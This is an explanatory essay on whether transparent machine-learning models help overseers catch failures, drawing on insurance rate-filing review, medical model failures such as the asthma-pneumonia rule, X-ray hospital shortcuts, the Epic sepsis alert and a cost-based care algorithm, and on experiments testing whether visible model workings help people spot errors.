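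Many of the questions are about how well the data support each factor. A GLM treats its data as fully reliable however few drivers a category contains, so reviewers check the margin of error around each multiplier. They also check its p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the variable had no real effect. The NAIC suggests questioning p-values above 5 percent, but warns that a low one means little if the insurer tried 1,000 variables and kept the best. If 1,000 independent variables all had no effect, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.1 percent or lower.

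The reviewer should also ask whether each factor makes sense. If an insurer uses murder or theft data to predict wind damage, for example, she should ask for a rational explanation, but not for proof of causation. She should then compare the multipliers the model indicates with those the insurer plans to use, because the two can differ.

Some insurers were already filing more complicated models. *Random Forest Models* (Kloese, 2021), a presentation by an NAIC actuary, reports that staff had reviewed additive models, tree ensembles and neural networks without any guidance written for those model types. The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) then adapted the questions to random forests and boosted trees.

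| Information | GLM list | Tree list |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each variable | Multipliers or coefficients, with significance tests | Plots made after training, such as Shapley plots |
| Rational explanation for each variable's effect | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| Five to ten sample cases with the model's output | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Reasons for choosing among modelling techniques | Level 3 | Level 2 |
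| Number and maximum depth of trees | Not applicable | Level 1 |

Without the multipliers, reviewers had to rely on post hoc explanation, and the insurer's account of why each variable matters became more important. One suggested plot, the partial dependence plot, shows how the average prediction changes as one variable changes and the others keep their values from the data. The NAIC cautions that this calculation assumes the variables are independent, so the plot, like SHAP, can include combinations of values that never occur.

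Insurers should also document the ensemble in enough detail for a later auditor to reproduce any price, using either diagrams of every tree or a list of if-then statements. But a tree with eight levels of questions, which the NAIC considers extremely deep, can have 256 endpoints. An ensemble of 1,000 such trees can have 256,000, far too many for an auditor to hold in mind.

These reviews depend on variables that have names and an expected direction. Kloese notes that insurers filed neural networks mostly to turn images into scores. Neither pixels nor a language model's internal values have an expected direction.

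### What have reviews caught?

There is little public evidence of what regulators gained by reading the models. States send insurers written objections, and an insurer may answer them, change its filing or withdraw it, but this process doesn't produce a count of faulty models or of the ways reviewers found the faults. NAIC staff do technical reviews for states that request them, but their reports are confidential. According to an NAIC manual (2025), staff do not write objections, recommend accepting or rejecting a model, or separately analyse whether it has a disparate impact.

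In 2013, Allstate told Maryland that its new risk model showed most of its customers there were paying the wrong price. It proposed using a second algorithm to decide how far to move each customer's premium towards the new price. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory. In 2020, journalists at The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed the customer records in the filing and found that the plan would have given the largest increases to some of the people who already paid the most, and only tiny discounts to people whose premiums were far too high.

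The journalists found this by comparing the prices the risk model calculated for customers with the prices Allstate planned to charge them, not by reading the model's factors. A regulator could make the same comparison with a black box if the insurer had to hand over both sets of prices.

As in lending, the duty to explain probably also prevents some failures that leave little public record. An insurer that expects to justify every multiplier has a reason to drop the ones it can't defend.

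### A neural network with readable factors

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, tested a neural network designed to be as readable as a GLM. The model adds up the effects of individual variables and selected pairs, each learned by a separate small network. A reader can therefore study graphs of these effects and ignore the weights inside the networks. The test is relevant to whether insurers would predict claims much better if they didn't have to use GLMs.

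The researchers added three constraints that actuaries, who price insurance, often want:

- **Monotonicity.** Expected claims must not fall as a driver's bonus-malus score, a record of past claims, gets worse. The model stores this curve as a row of values joined by straight lines. After each training step, the software adjusts any values that are out of order. This guarantees the right direction, whereas a penalty would only discourage the wrong one.
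- **Smoothness.** Training penalises sharp bends, which it measures as |s(x + h) − 2s(x) + s(x − h)| / h² at points a distance h apart on a curve s.
- **Sparsity.** The researchers first trained ten simple versions and dropped variables whose curves were nearly flat. They then tried pairs of the remaining variables one at a time, kept those that helped most, and retrained the whole model.

They tested it on 163,212 Belgian motor policies, predicting how many claims each policyholder would make. The final model used seven of the 11 available variables and five pairs. These are the errors on the fifth of the policies held back for testing, multiplied by 100:

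| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 38.03 | 36.86 | 21.77 |
| Additive model with spline curves | 38.40 | 37.29 | 23.88 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 38.01 | 36.91 | 22.50 |
| Boosted trees | 37.98 | 37.06 | 22.44 |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.95 | 36.81 | 21.72 |
| Interpretable network | 37.88 | 36.79 | 21.57 |

The first measure is high when a model gave a low probability to what happened, and the other two measure the distance between predicted and actual claims. The interpretable network did best on all three, but the differences are tiny. It improved on the GLM by 0.4 percent on the first measure and 0.2 percent on the second, and boosted trees did worse than the GLM on two of the three. The table covers only one split of the data and gives no margins of error, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ranking.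 As with loan defaults, luck limits how much any model can improve. A small improvement can still matter to an insurer if competitors with more precise prices attract the customers who cost it least to insure.

Laub and colleagues also created two artificial datasets, so they knew the true effect of each variable. The network correctly discarded two irrelevant variables and had the lowest error on the first two measures, but boosted trees had a lower mean absolute error. The test favoured additive models, because the true formula contained only effects of single variables and pairs. Even so, the network's curves missed some turning points when there was little noise and were too jagged when there was a lot. A validator therefore could not have told from the graphs alone which bends were real.

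### When a readable factor is a proxy

One of the five pairs in the Belgian model is latitude and longitude, which form a map of expected claims. A reviewer can see where prices rise, but the map doesn't show who lives there. The selection procedure dropped the policyholder's sex because it contributed almost nothing, but men and women may still pay different prices on average.

Ana's credit multiplier raises the same problem. Suppose drivers belong to two equally large groups, A and B. Half of all drivers have low credit scores, and group A makes up three quarters of the low scorers but only a quarter of the high scorers. Here are two possible explanations for the multiplier of 1.20:

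| Average claims cost | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: group A | $600 | $500 |
| Case 1: group B | $600 | $500 |
| Case 2: group A | $650 | $650 |
| Case 2: group B | $450 | $450 |
| All drivers, in either case | $600 | $500 |

In the first case, the score predicts costs within both groups. In the second, it only indicates which group someone is likely to be in and doesn't predict costs within either group, so a low scorer in group B costs the insurer $450 but pays a premium based on a cost of $600. The insurer's model doesn't include the group, so the multiplier is 600/500 = 1.20 in both cases.

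Under the tree list, reviewers should look closely at variables that may be proxies for a protected trait, by comparing average predictions with average observed costs. The credit score would pass that check in both cases, because low scorers do cost $600 on average. An outcome audit would also find the same average premiums in both cases, $575 for group A and $525 for group B. To tell the cases apart, an auditor has to compare costs at each score level within each group. Insurers seldom record race, so she would usually have to estimate it.

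Whether regulators should look for this is also disputed. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, objected to a draft of the 2020 guidance. NAMIC's *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* argues that a proxy or disparate-impact test for rating factors has no basis in the controlling law. Under the traditional standard, the multiplier in the first case is fair because it reflects costs, even though group A pays more. The second case is harder to defend, but without the score everyone there would pay $550, which is even further below group A's average cost.

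### Tests and explanations in current rules

Colorado regulates outcomes most directly. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected traits. In 2023 the state's insurance division drafted a testing rule for life insurers. Under the draft, an insurer estimates applicants' race from their names and addresses, then checks whether approval rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, or premiums by at least 5 percent, after adjusting for factors such as age. If they do, the insurer runs further tests on individual variables. An insurer can run all these tests whether or not its model is readable.

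The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, takes effect only in states that issue it themselves. Those states expect insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including testing for errors and bias. ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* reports that the mutual insurers objected here too, saying that "bias" is not the legal standard in insurance.

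Twelve states began piloting a set of questions about insurers' AI in March 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators want to know a system's purpose and data, how the insurer validated it, and whether the insurer can audit and explain an outcome. Some states used the questions in scheduled examinations and others sent them separately. The NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting, according to minutes from its *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

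At the same working group, an analyst from the rating agency AM Best suggested that insurers should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a system's result, changed it or stopped the process. He said that when asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human was in the loop, but that he had seen little documentation of this. A record of people intervening in these ways would be better evidence that failures were caught than a readable formula or a written policy.

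In August 2025, the European insurance authority EIOPA issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors. It interprets existing insurance law for systems that the AI Act does not ban or class as high-risk, such as motor pricing. EIOPA expects insurers to explain outcomes in terms that suit the audience, with stricter controls where the possible harm is greater. None of these US or European rules requires a model that people can read. Under the EIOPA opinion, insurers can use a model that is hard to explain if they compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight.

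## Which failures of medical models did transparency reveal?

Insurance regulators seldom publish what they find in a model. Medicine has a fuller public record, because researchers can publish a study of a failed model even when somebody else built it. Four well-known failures came to light in different ways:

| Model's purpose | Fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict death from pneumonia | Asthma lowered the predicted risk | A readable rule that surprised the team |
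| Detect pneumonia on chest X-rays | The network used signs of which hospital took the picture | A test at another hospital |
| Warn of sepsis | It missed most cases | A hospital's comparison of alerts with patient records |
| Choose patients for extra care | It predicted cost instead of need | An outcome audit by race |

Only the asthma fault came to light because people read a model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

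In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They trained eight kinds of model to predict death, using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. About 11 percent of these patients had died. Rich Caruana, a member of the team, later described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) and in a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017).

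The most accurate model was a neural network. A less accurate system that learned if-then rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked its doctors, who regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that had learned this pattern might recommend sending patients with asthma home without that treatment.

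The team then shelved the neural network. Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in it, but they assumed it had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct the network's predictions for patients with asthma, but they worried about other patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive care and so look like low-risk patients. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

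Giving up the neural network meant losing little accuracy on these records. Caruana and colleagues reported that its AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, though on another pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The original study, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared death rates among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. These rates differed by less than one percentage point between any two models.

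Neither that study nor the team's paper on rule learning, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), mentions the asthma rule, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts. But both papers warn of the underlying problem. The records covered only patients admitted to hospital, so anyone using the models had to assume that a patient with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. The researchers could see that danger from how the data were collected, but the rule identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was false.

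Reading the rules was not a complete check either. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules each. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues analyzed the same records with an additive model, an early form of the explainable boosting machine. They found the asthma pattern again, and also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana later said the same of heart disease. He suspects that patients with these conditions, like those with asthma, received faster and more aggressive care. He also says the rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. The additive model was at least as accurate as the black boxes they tried, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest.

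### Would a plot of the neural network have shown the same thing?

Explaining the network afterwards would probably have revealed the asthma failure. A validator could have made a partial dependence plot by comparing the network's average predicted risk with asthma set to "yes" for every patient and then to "no". There were only 46 variables, so the team could have checked them all.

The plot would have been flawed because one of the 46 variables counts how many of ten listed diseases a patient has, and asthma is on the list. If the validator switches asthma off but leaves the count at one, she creates an impossible patient, with a count of one but none of the ten diseases. The network never trained on such a patient, so its output might mean little. The additive model has a milder version of this problem. Asthma affects the score through both its own term and the curve for the number of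 diseases, so a reader who looks only at the asthma term misses part of its effect.

The additive model's main advantage is that a validator can inspect everything that affects its score: 46 terms for single variables and 10 for pairs. With the neural network, she could plot every variable and all 1,035 pairs and still miss an effect that depends on three variables at once. The team decided not to use the network because it might contain patterns they didn't know about, so a plot of asthma alone should not have reassured them.

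Readers can see every part of a transparent model and still not recognize what is wrong. The asthma term stood out because even people without medical training know that asthma is bad for the lungs. The age curve is harder to judge because it alone can't show why predicted risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, then drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might mean doctors treat the very old differently, or might be noise. They think the drop after 100 is probably noise because the data include so few people of that age.

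An odd curve sometimes reveals a fault in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which made no medical sense. The researchers checked and found no patients recorded in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

Readers also lack the time to check every term in a large model. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They discussed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. The model is as transparent in form as the pneumonia model, but a strange term could easily go unread among so many, and language models are far larger.

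It isn't obvious how to correct a pattern like the asthma one once someone has found it. As Caruana points out, the pattern is useful to an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care. It is dangerous only when the model decides who gets that care. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, but she can't learn the right value from the data, because they include no asthmatics treated at home. Deleting the variable may not help, because related ones such as wheezing remain.

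### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

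The Indiana test exposed the problem, but the results from the first two hospitals already contained a clue. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It scored higher on the combined images than on either set because telling the hospitals apart raised its score. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs at all, gives an AUC of 0.861. An overseer could have spotted this shortcut by splitting the test results by hospital.

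To confirm the explanation, the researchers made five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

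The network did as well in Indiana as in the ordinary test when the hospital an image came from gave no clue to the diagnosis. When the hospital was a strong clue, the network looked much better in the ordinary test but did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

Post hoc explanation contributed less to this discovery than people sometimes suggest. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Because the maps came from this separate network, they show how a network can identify a hospital but not what the pneumonia network used.

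Covering up the token would not have solved the problem, because the images also contained clues to the hospital that people could not see. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

Even within Mount Sinai, a network made no mistakes in telling portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers worked out how it did this only by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed.

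In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that COVID-19 models could be very accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but poor on X-rays from elsewhere. They suggest differences between X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned as possible reasons.

A test at a new hospital won't catch a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then do well on records from any hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, the patients who need the diagnosis. A heat map might help, because a radiologist would know that the tube comes after the diagnosis. But in the tests with planted hospital tags, maps from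 sound networks also highlighted the tag, so the radiologist would still need to compare the model's results on patients with and without tubes.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model set off alerts in 18 percent of all stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a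 Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as a penalised logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a lender's scorecard. It was a black box to the public mainly because it was proprietary, not because it was especially complicated.

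Publishing the formula might have exposed one weakness of the model, its use of antibiotics as predictors. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the prescription adds little to what the doctor knows. A clinician could have raised this objection after reading the list of inputs, but she could not have learned from the weights how many patients the model would miss in her hospital.

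Visible weights would not have shown that the sepsis model's target was poor, either. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he calls imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A formula can predict a billing code well, with every weight in the expected direction, and still warn too late or about the wrong patients.

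Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, so it is harder to read, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic also trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic changed several things at once, so the trees may not be responsible for the improvement. Still, the results show that developers can repair a model after outside criticism without making it more readable.

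The researchers also tested for the antibiotics problem from outside the model, by counting only the warnings that came before a clinician's first sign of suspicion (an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture). The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

It still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to reach that level ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another site's threshold could get very different results. These figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

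In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study exposed the first version's weakness, more than 100 health care organisations were still running that version, and 95 were using the new one.

### Cost in place of need

Some US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to choose whom to invite. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those put forward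 would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Using cost to measure health therefore made Black patients appear healthier than they were.

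An outcome audit revealed this failure only because the researchers checked the algorithm's scores against illness rather than cost. The algorithm would have passed a check against cost. They measured illness using diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results from the patients' records.

A more readable algorithm would probably not have helped much. Its formula would have shown that past costs and diagnoses predict future costs, as anyone would expect. The algorithm was openly designed to predict cost, so people could have found the fault at any time by asking whether cost was a good measure of need. Once the researchers asked, the repair was fairly simple. They worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess of illness among Black patients by 84 percent in national data.

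This lesson applies to language models more easily than the asthma case does, because it doesn't depend on named variables. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of answers, which are also a stand-in for what the developers want. An auditor can check highly rated answers against a separate measure, such as whether they are true, without looking inside the model.

### Should medicine require explanations?

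Two papers from 2021 argue against making explanations a condition for using medical AI. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, say current explanation methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, doctors tend to assume the network found what they would have looked for there. The paper recommends testing models thoroughly, including at other hospitals. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also doubt post hoc explanations and want regulators to focus on direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as clinical trials.

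Rudin's main paper contains an answer to both, though it predates them. She shares their distrust of post hoc explanations, which leave a developer with two models to troubleshoot, but she thinks reading a transparent model helps developers improve it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Rudin reports that the team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it.

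The asthma case supports her view over a policy of relying on tests alone. The neural network would have passed tests on records from any other hospital that treated asthmatics aggressively, because those records would have agreed with its predictions. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions might have exposed the fault, but perhaps only after some patients with asthma had been sent home and become worse. The sepsis and cost cases support her critics, because reading those models would not have shown how well they performed or whether their targets were right.

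Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, agree with Rudin on readable models and also call for tests on data from outside the hospital that supplied the training records. A hospital can ask for both. It gives up little by doing so when the data is a table of patient records, because an additive model can match a black box there. For X-rays, it usually can't get a fully readable model, so it has to depend more on testing.

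### What US developers have to disclose

US law gives developers an incentive to make medical models' advice easy to check, though it doesn't require the models to be readable. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as X-ray networks.

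In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers meet this condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how they tested it. A developer can do this for a black box. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

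A separate federal rule covers predictive tools that come with certified health record software, as Epic's does. Since January 2025, developers have had to give hospitals information about each tool they supply, including what it predicts, which patients the training data covered, whether it uses race as an input and how it performed in outside tests. A developer that has no outside test can say so. These disclosures cover the target and the evidence from other hospitals, which mattered most in the sepsis and cost cases, but they would not have revealed the asthma pattern. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the requirements to reduce the burden on developers. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same information in its contract or test the tool itself.

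## Do people catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works?

The US exemption for clinical software whose advice clinicians can review is a useful safeguard only if people notice more of a model's mistakes when they can see its reasons. Researchers have tested this on members of the public, clinicians and data scientists, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

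Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments in New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. One version of the model used two variables:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version of the model used eight variables and was about equally accurate. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments that both versions priced the same to the nearest $100,000, with one exception, so the groups got almost identical advice. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

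In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then priced 12 more without feedback. For each of the 12, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. A fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Their advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the paper's test statistics), where a standard deviation is the typical spread among participants. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

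But on the ten ordinary apartments, these people followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable version as a black box. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were better than the participants' estimates. Having a model at all improved estimates by about 1.1 standard deviations, a far larger effect than seeing how it worked.

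The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-variable formula prices it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. Anyone who could see the formula could have spotted this, but people who saw a formula corrected the price less than people who saw a black box, staying about $37,000 closer to the model's prediction. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, but it grew to 0.34 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical US levels.

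The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-variable model predicted $1.19 million. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's price than people who didn't, yet the paper reports that their estimates were significantly further from the sale price. These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the two prices can only move away from one by moving towards the other.

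### Was there too much to look at?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the formula did harm. The extra numbers may have overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed the prediction accurately, and because the prediction was far too high, so was the number on their screen.

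In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. In the fourth, 800 people used only the two-variable model and did not have to guess its predictions. Half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These are the effects of showing the formula on estimates for the three-bathroom apartment, again converted from the test statistics:

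| Experiment | How much closer people stayed to the model's wrong price when they saw the formula (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1: guess the model's prediction first | 0.19 |
| 2: the same, with lower prices | 0.34 |
| 3: estimate the price before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4: no guess, no warning | 0.37 |
| 4: no guess, with a warning | 0.00 |

Nobody made a guess in the fourth experiment, so anchoring on one can't have caused the harm. The warning removed the harm for this apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the effect from 0.35 to 0.16, and it was no longer statistically significant.

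Other results point to overload. In the first two experiments, the group that saw the eight-variable formula was the worst of the four at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied.

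Overload isn't the only possible explanation. The formula in the fourth experiment had just three numbers. Being able to follow the sum step by step may make a price look justified, even when one of the weights is unreasonable. A warning would help in that case too.

Two fairly easy remedies don't require a readable model. A lender could ask a loan officer for her own judgement before showing her the model's score, or have software flag applicants unlike those in the training data. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues already knew which apartments the model got wrong when they wrote the warnings, and a lender wouldn't know this about its applicants. Software that flags unusual applicants would also miss errors caused by a shortcut in the model that affects ordinary-looking ones.

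### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

A 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour and published in the medical journal JAMA tested whether post hoc explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

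Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from reasonably accurate models and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
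|---|---|---|
| No AI (all clinicians) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of those points. The margin of error ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

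According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still accepted its diagnosis of pneumonia. A map can show that the model used the bones but not that it used them to estimate age. A readable model that listed "aged 80 or over" as its main reason might have been easier to reject, but the trial did not include one.

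The clinicians also saw only three biased predictions each. Someone who reviewed hundreds of these maps would have been much more likely to notice that the model kept using the bones.

Heat maps have added little to good models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not significant.

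Bad explanations can do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study in which meaningless explanations made it harder for the 60 participants to judge how well an AI system was performing. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate both with the AI's help and afterwards, when they worked alone.

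### Explanations that people can check

Some experiments have had better results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses one in which people tried to detect deceptive writing. They did better when they saw similar examples or when LIME highlighted the words that influenced the model's prediction. But they also did better when the software highlighted words at random. Random highlighting gives no information about the model, so at least some of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps closer reading.

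Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a readable model on 705 people in two studies. The model had a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named variables that its predictions pass through. In one study, it classified emails as fraudulent or not using six features, such as time pressure. In the other, it told two species of sparrow apart using six visible features, such as a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

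| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and detected features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features that users can change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw either version with visible features were not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw only the answer. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the features were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer. This difference was only just statistically significant, and the sparrow study found no similar significant difference.

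About a third of the participants who could change a feature and watch the answer update never did so. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86 percent, significantly higher than among participants who saw only the answer. The people who used the controls may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

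Visible workings helped a little here but did harm in the apartment experiments, perhaps partly because people could check the features the sparrow model detected. Anyone can look at a photograph and see whether the bird has a striped chest. Participants changed 33 percent of the features that the model had detected wrongly and only 5 percent of those it had got right. In the apartment experiments, every fact on the screen was true, and the fault was in the weight the model gave to bathrooms, which is hard to judge while pricing a single apartment.

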